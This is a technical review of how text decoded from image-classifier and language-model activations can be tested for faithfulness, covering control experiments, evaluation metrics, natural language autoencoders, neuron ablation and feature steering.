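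The most informative comparison may be between training and test pictures from the same group. The ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but did poorly on its worst group of test pictures. That group may well be waterbirds on land, since Taghanaki and colleagues describe them as particularly hard for most classifiers. The training and test pictures of waterbirds on land show the same kinds of birds against the same kinds of forests, so captions should be about equally likely to mention trees, grass or water in both. If the decoded text still differed, that could help explain why the network classifies the training pictures so much better. TExplain's word clouds combine these pictures with the waterbirds on water, so they can't show such a difference. Even a separate count would be imprecise with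 only 56 training pictures. If the decoded text mentioned water for half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 63%.

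## Control tests of whether the words come from the features

When the decoded text for a duck picture contains "water", the reason may have little to do with what this particular classifier learned:

- The picture shows water, and almost any adequate encoder would pass that on.
- The translator learned from its training captions that ducks and water go together.
- The language decoder tends to write "water" after "a duck swimming in the".

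More than one of these can be true at once. To tell them apart, a researcher can change one part of the method, keep the rest, and see whether the word becomes more or less frequent:

| Possible source of "water" | Control | Result that would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | Caption the pictures with a separate model, or decode an unrelated classifier | "Water" is about as frequent as before |
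| The translator's training captions | Retrain the translator on captions where ducks appear with water no more often than other animals do | "Water" becomes rarer for ducks on grass |
| The language prior | Use features from unrelated pictures, an untrained encoder or a second language decoder | "Water" stays frequent with the wrong features, or changes with the decoder |
| What this classifier learned | Compare a classifier that has a planted bias with one that doesn't | The text names the planted object more often for the biased classifier |

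### Changing one part at a time

The cheapest of these controls keeps the translator and the language decoder and gives them features from other pictures. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Features given to the translator | Sentences that mention water |
|---|---|
| Ducks on lakes | 80% |
| Ducks on grass | 75% |
| Pictures chosen at random | 10% |

If "water" came only from the language prior, it would be about equally frequent in all three rows. The result for ducks on grass shows that the word depends almost entirely on the duck. A researcher who compared only ducks on lakes with random pictures would miss this and might conclude that the features encode water. Retraining the translator on balanced captions would help to explain why the word depends on the duck. If "water" then became rare for ducks on grass but stayed frequent for ducks on lakes, the features encode water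 and the old translator relied on the duck instead. If it became equally rare for both, the features probably contain little information about the background.

Another control replaces the encoder with an untrained copy and trains a new translator for it. LiMBeR's comparison of encoders included this control, and the resulting text had almost no connection with the pictures. But an untrained network still passes on some information, such as the picture's main colours, and the new translator could learn that captions of mostly blue pictures often mention water. A word that still appears with the untrained encoder may therefore come from the picture, though not from anything the classifier learned in training.

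A second language decoder also needs its own translator, trained on the same pictures and captions. If a word becomes much rarer with the new decoder, it probably came partly from the old one. Unchanged frequency is less informative because the word could still come from the decoders, since any two language models trained on English text will associate ducks with swimming in water.

Planting a bias in the training data gives the researcher a known answer to look for. Suppose one training set has a traffic cone in 95% of its duck pictures and in few others, while a second set has the same number of cones spread evenly over all classes. The researcher trains a classifier on each set and decodes both classifiers' features on the same test pictures. If cones appear more often in the text for the biased classifier, and this holds for several retrained translators, the difference comes from the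 features. Cones are a better choice than water because neither the captions nor the language decoder would make them likely in a description of a duck.

A lack of difference would be harder to interpret, because both classifiers might encode cones equally well. The networks Kirichenko and colleagues studied encoded the background whether or not they relied on it. A probe on the features can check for this before anyone concludes that the translator is at fault.

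Taghanaki and colleagues planned a similar test for TExplain. When they introduce their experiments, they describe one on an altered dataset of cats and dogs, designed to make an encoder learn features that occur together, but they don't include it in the tests they report.

### TExplain's three tests

The TExplain paper does report three "faithfulness tests". The first used pictures in which pieces of the background hide the object. The paper shows examples that the classifier labelled as before, and argues that the classifier must be using something other than the object, which TExplain should name. For a steam locomotive, the word clouds featured "smoke", "train" and "track", which the paper describes as shortcuts that the classifier relies on.

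The unchanged label is good evidence that the classifier can recognise the class from what remains of the picture, but it doesn't show which of the remaining things matter. With the locomotive hidden, smoke and tracks are among the few things left to describe, so an ordinary captioning model would probably name them too. "Train" is also an odd shortcut, since it is another word for the object. A more informative test would include pictures where hiding the object did change the label. If decoded text mentioned tracks more often when the label stayed the same, and captions didn't, the word would at least be connected to the classifier's behaviour.

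The second test used human raters. In one group of questions, raters saw a picture with TExplain's ten most frequent words and said how many matched it. In another, they saw the classifier's top prediction and TExplain's top word and said whether the two were relevant to each other. Taghanaki and colleagues report that raters consistently found matching words and that the top word was often relevant to the prediction.

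None of the rival explanations would lower these ratings much. Words taken from the picture will match it. A translator or language decoder that adds "water" to every description of a duck will also be right most of the time, and "water" is relevant to "duck" whether or not the classifier has encoded water. As a useful control, the raters could also have judged each list of words against a different picture from the same class. If the lists matched the other pictures almost as well, they would describe the class and not the features of a particular picture.

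The third test replaced the classifier with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. Stable Diffusion first computes a latent, a compressed set of numbers, and a decoder network then turns the latent into a picture. Taghanaki and colleagues took captions from COCO for categories such as "kitchen" and generated 100 pictures from each. They applied TExplain to the latents and the captioning model BLIP to the finished pictures, then compared the two sets of text over 26 categories:

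| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Vectors that BERT computes for the sentences | 0.845 |
| ROUGE | Shared words and phrases | 40.39 |
| METEOR | Matching words, including related forms | 38.95 |

The TExplain paper takes the similarity of about 0.85 as a sign that the method identifies learned features, but it doesn't give scores for mismatched pairs, which are needed to interpret the number. Most kitchens contain a stove, a sink and cupboards, so the text for one kitchen may resemble the caption of any other. If mismatched kitchens scored 0.83, the result would show little more than that TExplain recognised a kitchen. The two texts may also be similar because they share a style, since the pictures came from COCO captions and the translator described in the paper finished its training on COCO.

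A bigger problem is that Stable Diffusion makes the picture from the latent, so the latent has to contain nearly everything the picture shows. A classifier's features don't have to, since training can remove details that don't help with the classes, and the main reason to decode the features is to find out which details remain. The test shows that a translator can produce relevant text from features that nobody designed to be read as words. But because the latent and the picture contain almost the same information, the test can't show whether TExplain's text would reflect a difference between the features and the picture.

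### Why agreement with the picture is not enough

A small example shows how agreement with pictures can favour the wrong text. Suppose that 90 of 100 duck pictures show water and the other ten show grass. One classifier encodes both the bird and the background, and another encodes only the bird. We count a description as right if it mentions water exactly when the picture shows it:

| Classifier and decoded text | Right, out of 100 pictures | Right, out of the 10 on grass |
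|---|---|---|
| Encodes bird and background; text mentions water when it is there | 100 | 10 |
| Encodes only the bird; text always mentions water | 90 | 0 |
| Encodes only the bird; text never mentions water | 10 | 10 |

The last row faithfully describes a classifier that ignores backgrounds, yet it agrees with only ten pictures. The text that mentions water, which is not in the features, agrees with 90. Anyone who chose a translator by its agreement with captions or human raters would therefore prefer the one that adds details missing from the features.

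Testing only on pictures of ducks on grass reveals invented mentions of water, but it can't distinguish the two faithful texts. That requires separate evidence of what the features contain, which could come from a probe trained and tested on pictures where half of the ducks are on water. If the probe does no better than chance, the features probably don't encode water in a form that is easy to read, so the word "water" in the decoded text probably has another source.

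### Do frequent words come from the features?

Taghanaki and colleagues keep only frequent words to reduce hallucinations. This removes words that the decoder writes by chance, but it can't remove "water" if the language prior and the training captions make the decoder write it often for any duck.

The filter can also remove the most informative words about the features. People seldom mention textures in captions, so even when the features encode a texture, the decoded text might mention it in only 1% of sentences. The filter would then remove the word for that texture along with the accidental words.

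A better filter would compare how often each word appears when the translator receives one picture's features with how often it appears for other pictures of the same class. Suppose "water" appears in 70% of the sentences for one duck picture and 65% of those for other ducks, while "reeds" appears in 4% and 0.2%. "Water" is then only 1.08 times as frequent as expected for a duck, while "reeds" is 20 times as frequent, so "reeds" is much more likely to reflect this picture's features, although it would rank far below "water" in a word cloud. MILAN's correction for common phrases follows the same principle. But comparing within a class hides anything the features encode for the whole class, so detecting a bias shared by all duck pictures still requires the planted control.

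### Testing a description on the neuron itself

A description of a single neuron can be tested on new pictures, so the result doesn't depend on how well the words fit the original ones. If a neuron responds to water, new pictures of water should activate it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general form of this test. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the description, and the test compares the neuron's activations for these pictures with its activations for a control set of ordinary pictures. Ferrando and colleagues later used a similar test for SAE labels.

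CoSy has two scores. The first, AUC, takes every pair of one generated and one control picture and gives the share in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The second is the mean activation difference:

MAD = (mean for generated pictures − mean for control pictures) / standard deviation for control pictures

Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on neurons in the output layer, each of which stands for a known class. For a ResNet-18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and an average MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for randomly chosen class names. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than real pictures of the same class, but the two ranges of activation overlapped strongly.

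Unlike the human ratings of TExplain's words, CoSy tests the network's response. But its generated pictures can bring back the problem of objects that usually appear together. A text-to-image model prompted for a duck will often add water, so a neuron that responds only to water could pass the test with the label "duck". Prompting for a duck on grass would be a simple control.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 such metrics and finds another weakness in the scores. It starts with a neuron that responds to pets and six pictures of single animals (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by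 the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct description is "pet", "animal" gets the same recall and "dog" or "cat" gets the same precision, so only IoU picks out "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers measure recall when they show people a neuron's top pictures and ask whether the description fits. The ratings of TExplain's words have a similar fault, because a word like "outdoors" would match most pictures and nobody checked whether the words would also fit other pictures.

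They turned this idea into two sanity checks. One starts with the correct labels for a concept and removes half of them at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The other adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too general. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Averaged over several vision and language settings, the score fell noticeably for these shares of neurons:

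| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| AUC as used in CoSy | 52.8% | 99.99% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

The failures mostly involve neurons that are rarely active. For example, a neuron might respond equally to ten cats among 10,000 pictures and to nothing else. The description "black cat" fits five of the cats. Each black cat activates the neuron more strongly than 9,990 of the other 9,995 pictures do, so the AUC is 0.9995, almost the same as for a perfect description. The IoU is 0.5, because the description misses half of the activating pictures.

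Generated pictures make this fault hard to avoid. If the description is "black cat" and the program draws only black cats, the test can't show that the neuron also responds to tabbies and that the description is too narrow. By the same reasoning, the description "water" would get an excellent CoSy score for a neuron that responds to water, snow and glass. CoSy is still in use, for example as a benchmark in *LINE* (2026), but Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on such scores alone. They also describe their own checks as a minimum, so passing them doesn't prove that a metric is reliable.

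### When the describing model answers for itself

The most thorough tests of the rival explanations come from research on language models. These tests don't involve image features, so they are evidence only by analogy, but their methods have much the same structure. One language model, the verbalizer, receives activations from another, the target, and describes them in words. These activations are vectors inside the target, like the feature vectors inside an image model.

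Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, began with the equivalent of an image-only baseline. In earlier benchmarks, the target read a short text, for example about the United States, and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency from the activations. Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer the text itself and no activations. They compared this with two methods: LIT, which trains the verbalizer to answer questions about a whole layer of activations, and Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation without further training. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

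| Language model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method did better than reading the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. With a full layer of activations, this approach scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% on athletes' sports, compared with 84% for LIT. The verbalizer could therefore succeed just by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

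To test for information that only the target had, they planted some. They invented people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and trained the target on their biographies but not the verbalizer. In the first version, the attributes suited the people's names. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, both the names and the attributes were made up. The results for country of origin were:

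| Version | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled attributes | 3% | 2% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The other two rows show that LIT reached 72% mostly by guessing the country from the name, rather than by decoding. When the target had learned the shuffled attributes, the verbalizer's answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. In a reversed experiment, only the verbalizer had learned about made-up people, and LIT still gave answers that matched their made-up attributes for 12–45% of questions, depending on the attribute. Those answers can't have come from the target, which had never seen the made-up attributes.

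The verbalizer may have scored low because the target's activations held little information about these people in an accessible form. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a probe on the target's activations reached only 18–38%, where guessing would give at least 10%.

A study of ducks and water resembles the version with attributes that suit the names, because the decoder can guess the answer from what usually goes together. Replacing the water with traffic cones makes the study resemble the shuffled version. An image decoder would not necessarily do as badly there, because its translator learns from real pictures and the cone is visible in the picture. Still, the results show why a decoder that correctly names objects that usually appear together may fail on unexpected combinations.

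### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) add a check that TExplain lacks. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation h, and a second model, the reconstructor, has to compute the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction ĥ is close to h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in 2026 at Anthropic, an AI company. They score it by the fraction of variance explained:

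FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a system that always guessed the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that the original NLAs scored about 0.6–0.8.

The descriptions evidently carry information about the activations, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this doesn't make them true. For example, a verbalizer could write "tennis match" for every duck and "violin" for every sparrow, and the reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activations well from false descriptions. To keep the text readable, the creators of NLAs first train the verbalizer on summaries written by the language model Claude, then penalise it for moving far from that style. They acknowledge that the reconstruction objective itself doesn't require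 the text to be readable or relevant. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score has nevertheless become the main criterion that users of NLAs apply.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner suggests that the worry is realistic. They started one NLA from plausible descriptions and another from implausible ones. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that the two ended with nearly the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's.

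Denamganaï tested whether reconstruction can distinguish true descriptions from false ones. He used an NLA's reconstructor to turn its descriptions of activations from 40 conversations back into vectors, then checked whether each vector was closer to the real activation than the vector from a competing description. The original description's vector was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. He then had another language model change a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright" compliance. The original's vector was closer than the altered version's only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

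The angles between the vectors help explain this. The reconstructions were already about 22 degrees away from the real activations, and the reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to whether the claims were true. A single false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

This experiment used one NLA, and the 60.2% has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%. It also assumes that the original descriptions were true. But the conditions favoured the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the comparison used the real activation. Denamganaï suggests adding false competitors to the training, so that a description has to rule them out. The same test would suit image models. For example, "a duck on a lake" and "a duck on grass" differ in the background, which is the detail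 that matters when checking for a spurious correlation between ducks and water. If the score hardly changes between the two descriptions, it can't confirm either.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) includes a control for copying. One of the paper's NLAs received activations from 12 consecutive words or word pieces and often quoted the original text. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 words or word pieces, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. A system that just repeats the input can therefore achieve much of a good reconstruction score. Bazzani and Mossing didn't find that copying harmed the NLA's results on their other tests.

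Those tests also produced some favourable evidence. The language model Qwen3-8B had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking the question, it was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions had revealed information that the model encoded but didn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so whether a description beats the text-only baseline depends on which model reads the text. An image-only baseline has the same weakness, because a poor captioning model would be easy to beat.

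Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided the input's influence by describing vectors that no text had produced. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". Across four language models, 80–87% of the descriptions named the missing fourth word, and they almost never named the subtracted one. Even in analogies where the third word's activation alone never led to the fourth word, 77–82% of the descriptions named it, so the text followed the vector rather than the verbalizer's associations with the third word.

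Blasi Núñez and colleagues also ran a version of the planted control, using copies of the same models that were each fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and had the NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. Because both models receive the same prompt, subtraction largely cancels out its content and leaves mostly what the fine-tuning changed. For image models, a researcher could subtract the features of an ordinary classifier from those of a copy fine-tuned on biased pictures. Subtraction wouldn't make sense for two classifiers trained separately, since the numbers in their features don't correspond.

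Changes to the training can reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. A better reconstruction score also didn't always mean a more useful description. Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training, but those for books' historical periods and for mathematical reasoning then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

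Bazzani and Mossing's test with misleading hints comes closest to showing what a model uses. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then removed the hint to find out whether it had caused a wrong answer. A judge tried to work this out from the NLA's description of the activation at the hint. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 rounds made the judge noticeably more accurate, so this was one of the least responsive tests. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case no description could supply it.

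## Interventions that test whether the model uses what the words name

To find out what a model would have done with different features, a researcher has to change the picture, the features or the weights and compare the outputs. A description of the model's features can't show this.

### Encoded but unused

Suppose a classifier's feature vector has two numbers. A duck adds (1, −1) to it and water adds (1, 1), so a duck on a lake gives (2, 0) and a duck on grass gives (1, −1). A probe that adds the two numbers gets 2 for the lake and 0 for the grass, so it detects water perfectly. If the classifier subtracts the second number from the first, it gets 2 both times. It uses both numbers, and both carry information about water, but water adds the same amount to each, so the subtraction cancels its effect on the output.

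The same calculation works for longer vectors. Let u be the last layer's weights for "waterbird" minus its weights for "landbird". Adding a vector d to the features changes the difference between the two scores by d · u. In the example, d is (1, 1) and u is (1, −1), so the change is zero. For the last layer, this result is exact if the researcher knows the direction d in which water moves the features. For earlier layers, the effect also depends on the layers that follow, so the researcher has to make the change and run the rest of the network.

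TExplain's translator probably receives 576 vectors that the classification layer doesn't, so changing them could completely change the decoded text without changing the predicted class.

Each place to intervene has drawbacks. A mask over the water in a picture may also hide the duck's reflection, and it leaves a patch unlike anything in the training pictures. Changing the features is more selective, but may create a vector that no picture would produce. Switching off a neuron affects everything else it encodes. A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

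### Masking the named region

Taghanaki and colleagues trained a vision transformer on Waterbirds, decoded its features for every training picture and selected the pictures whose most frequent word was not "bird". They assumed that the classifier attended too much to spurious features in these pictures. They used Grad-CAM to find the area named by each picture's most frequent word, masked that area, and trained the classifier further on only the masked pictures.

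They compared this with random masks and with MaskTune, which masks the areas a heat map marks as important, without using words. The table gives the accuracy over three runs, in per cent:

| Test pictures | Before masking | Random masks | MaskTune | TExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 98.20 ± 0.72 | 98.14 ± 1.76 | 97.63 ± 2.22 | 97.96 ± 0.25 |
| Subgroup 2 | 89.49 ± 5.35 | 90.10 ± 2.80 | 93.62 ± 5.11 | 94.06 ± 1.82 |
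| Subgroup 3 | 97.95 ± 1.15 | 98.03 ± 1.97 | 97.96 ± 2.25 | 98.12 ± 0.47 |
| Worst group | 89.79 ± 8.13 | 91.72 ± 2.49 | 95.20 ± 5.33 | 95.63 ± 2.55 |
| Average | 96.34 ± 2.12 | 96.59 ± 0.91 | 97.10 ± 0.71 | 97.39 ± 0.16 |

The paper calls the gain in the worst group substantial, but three runs with such large spreads can't establish that. The paper doesn't define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations, the gain of 5.8 points has a standard error of 4.9, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about −12 to +24 points. If they are standard errors, the interval is wider still. TExplain's lead of 0.4 points over MaskTune is far too small to show a difference between the two methods.

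The paper also reports that TExplain improved on the original classifier in each of the three runs. This is slightly better evidence, because comparing within runs removes some of the variation between them. But if masking had no effect and each run were equally likely to show an improvement or not, all three would still show an improvement one time in eight.

Another problem is that subgroup 2 has a lower average than the "worst group" row in every column. That would be impossible if the row gave the lowest accuracy from each run, so it probably follows one fixed group. The gain for subgroup 2 is 4.6 points.

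MaskTune achieved almost the same accuracy without the words, so even a reliable gain would not show that the words had helped. Their main benefit may be that fewer pictures need masks. TExplain masked only 29% of the training pictures (26% in the table), while MaskTune masked all of them. According to the text, random masking masked as many pictures as TExplain did, but the table lists 100%. If the table is right, random masking and TExplain differed in how many pictures they masked as well as in where they put the masks.

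It's also unclear how much the words determined where the masks went. Grad-CAM normally makes a heat map for one of the classifier's classes, and "water" isn't one of them. The paper doesn't explain how Grad-CAM found the area for a word. If the masks covered the area that most affected the class score, the experiment was close to MaskTune on a smaller set of pictures.

Further training on the selected pictures might have helped even without masks. Landbirds on water make up 4% of the full training set, but they would make up about 15% of the selection if TExplain mostly selected pictures with water backgrounds. Training on the same pictures without masks would be a simple control.

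A more direct test would leave the classifier's weights unchanged. A researcher could mask the water in a test picture, measure the change in the "waterbird" probability, and compare it with the change from masking an equally large area elsewhere. If masking the water changed the probability more, and this held across many pictures whose decoded text mentions water, the word would name something the original classifier uses.

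### Switching off neurons by their descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports an experiment on weights that used MILAN's descriptions of single neurons. The researchers planted a bias by taking ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training pictures each and writing the correct class name in the corner of half the pictures. Every test picture had a randomly chosen class name instead, which was usually wrong. A ResNet-18 trained on this dataset got 69.9% of ordinary pictures right, but only 58.8% of those with random names. This drop shows that the network uses the writing, and the descriptions were meant to help find the neurons responsible.

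MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 neurons the researchers examined. They switched off these neurons one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out pictures from the biased training data. Then they switched the neurons off cumulatively, starting with those that had reduced accuracy least when switched off alone. Switching off 13 of them raised accuracy on the pictures with random names by 4.9 points, which recovered 44% of the lost accuracy.

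That figure depends on using pictures with misleading names to decide how many neurons to remove. Without such pictures, accuracy rose by 3.1 points, recovering 28% of the loss. That number is more relevant to someone who doesn't yet know how new pictures will differ from the training set. When the researchers ignored the descriptions and applied the same ordering to all neurons, accuracy rose by less than one point. The descriptions therefore seem to have picked out neurons that contributed to the errors, although the experiment used one network and a bias that MILAN could easily name.

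The order of removal may have limited the gain. Half of the held-out pictures had the correct name written on them, so switching off a neuron important for reading names would probably have lowered accuracy on those pictures, which would have put that neuron late in the order. Testing neurons one at a time can also make them look unimportant when many carry the same information. We therefore can't conclude that the network made little use of the other 287 neurons.

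A broader experiment in the same paper switched off neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet, 2% at a time, in an order based on the wording of their descriptions. Accuracy fell faster when neurons with many adjectives or prepositions in their descriptions were switched off first than when the order was random or based on nouns. It fell more slowly when the first neurons switched off had descriptions that combined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes".

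This suggests that neurons for attributes and spatial relations matter more to the network, but their layer could also explain the result. Neurons described with adjectives are most common in early layers, whose output every later layer depends on, while neurons that combine different things are more common in late layers. Comparing each group with random neurons from the same layers would show whether a neuron's description helps predict its importance once its layer is known.

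### Generating pictures from a description

Removing a neuron described as "text" doesn't show that the network uses text unless the description is right. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke et al., 2026) used generated pictures to check descriptions of neurons in macaque monkeys, much as CoSy does for artificial neurons. It studied 438 neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process vision, and 205 in V4, a middle stage.

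The study couldn't show a monkey millions of pictures, so it used digital twins, networks trained to predict the recorded responses of real neurons. For each neuron, the twin predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions of the 15 pictures with the strongest predicted responses and summarised what they had in common. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, it did the same for the 15 pictures with the weakest predicted responses. An image generator made new pictures from the summaries, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

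Words are poor at specifying where in the picture a shape should be, or at what size and angle. Lad and colleagues therefore searched for the best rotation, scale and position of each generated picture. They gave random pictures the same treatment as a control, because this search can raise or lower the response whatever the picture shows. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best picture reached each threshold, relative to the responses to natural pictures:

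| Area | Threshold | Pictures from the description | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The large differences from the control show that the descriptions conveyed much of what drives the twins. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron are also useful, because they make a second prediction that can fail. That prediction failed for 43% of the V1 neurons tested. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may lack words for some of the simple patterns V1 responds to. If so, text decoded from the early layers of an image model may have the same problem.

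The thresholds are fairly lenient. A picture at the 95th percentile still produces a weaker response than 60,000 of the ImageNet pictures, and Lad and colleagues note that this is a lower standard than matching the original 15. A description can also pass while leaving something out. For one V4 neuron, the description correctly named an eye-like shape, but the generated pictures didn't fully reflect that the background colour doesn't affect the neuron's response.

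No monkey saw the generated pictures, and the twin that scored them had also selected the original ones. If a twin wrongly predicted that a neuron responds to eyes, the summary would mention eyes, the generator would draw them and the twin would repeat the mistake when scoring them. This problem doesn't arise in an artificial network, where a program can measure the unit's response directly. But finding out whether the network uses the unit would still require an experiment like MILAN's.

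### Activating a feature on a blank picture

Ferrando and colleagues started from the feature instead of the description. They gave a vision-language model a plain white picture and, in one layer of its image encoder, replaced the vector z at every position with

z + αd

Here d is the direction of one feature found by their sparse autoencoder (SAE), and α sets the strength of the change. They told the model that the picture highlighted a visual element and asked for a one-sentence description. If the direction represents branches, the answer should mention branches even though the picture is blank.

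Steering avoids the contextual bias of labels based on top-activating pictures because it uses a blank picture, which has no bird that could be labeled instead of the branch. But labels from steering generally scored lower. The table compares them with labels from top pictures and with labels from a combined method, which adds the same direction while the model processes the top pictures. The table shows the versions of these two methods that use heat maps.

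| Encoder and layer | Measure | Steering | Top pictures | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | AUROC | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, middle | IoU | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Gemma 3, later | AUROC | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| Gemma 3, later | IoU | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.183 |
| InternVL3, middle | AUROC | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |
| InternVL3, middle | IoU | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.203 |

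AUROC is the score from the test with pictures generated from the label. For IoU, a segmentation model marks the parts of the feature's top pictures that fit the label, and a program measures how much these parts overlap with the regions where the feature was active. Steering did better on IoU than labeling from top pictures, though the two were roughly equal in the two middle layers when the top pictures were shown with inactive regions hidden rather than with heat maps. The results may differ between the two scores because a label like "branches" locates the feature correctly but is too vague to generate pictures that activate it strongly.

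Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the particular direction. For 1,000 features in Gemma 3, steering with each feature's own direction gave an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.439 for random directions of the same length and 0.448 when they shuffled the directions among the features. So the words must come at least partly from the feature. Each method can also be used to check the other, because labels from top pictures usually scored higher when steering produced a similar label.

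The language model can still add words of its own. Given the blank picture and no added direction, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 described a blank white space, but the 27-billion-parameter version described a stylised "bird in flight". That version also gave the best labels when steered, so a better explainer isn't necessarily less prone to invention. In a study of birds and their backgrounds, this default answer could be mistaken for a description of a feature. Running the model without the added direction, several times and with several prompts, would show which words to distrust.

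Steering changes a description written by a language model, so it shows how the language model interprets the direction. Natural pictures may never produce the direction at the strength used in steering, or equally at every position. Steering also doesn't show whether a classifier relies on the direction. To test that, a researcher would add or remove the direction while the classifier processed real pictures and measure the change in its class scores.

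### What a language model reads from the features

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* introduces DaP, a method for finding the directions that a vision-language model uses to answer a question. DaP computes how the model's answer would change if the image features changed slightly. An ordinary probe may find any direction that correlates with its labels, even one the model doesn't use.

For a fixed question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?", DaP treats the model's language decoder as if it were linear:

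h ≈ b + J(v − v₀)

Here v is the average of the image vectors that cover the object, v₀ is the average of v over a few sample pictures, and h is the vector from which the model computes its next word. The matrix J contains the derivatives of h with respect to v, averaged over the sample pictures, and b is the average of h. If wₜ is the model's stored vector for word t, the word's score is

wₜ · b + wₜ · J(v − v₀)

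The first term is the same for every picture, so it acts as a word prior. It made "gray" about 49 times as probable as "silver", which the paper attributes to some words being more common than others. It also made "blue" about 33 times as probable as "red", because of the colours in the sample pictures.

Such a prior can easily reverse an answer. Suppose the second term gives "silver" a score 2 higher than "gray". By itself, this would make "silver" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "gray". With the prior, "gray" becomes 49/7.4, or about 6.6, times as probable as "silver". A researcher counting the answers would then find many grey objects and few silver ones, whatever the features encoded. DaP therefore drops the first term from the scores and uses it only to shortlist suitable words. Without the shortlist, it might answer "taxi" when asked for a colour.

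These ratios show how strong a language prior can be even when the question allows only a few plausible words. They don't measure how often the full model confuses grey with silver, because the full model isn't linear and can overcome its prior more easily.

The formula also gives a direction for steering. To change the answer from "yellow" to "pink", DaP moves the object's image vectors along

δ = Jᵀ(w_pink − w_yellow)

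Within the linear approximation, no other change of the same size raises the score of "pink" relative to "yellow" by more.

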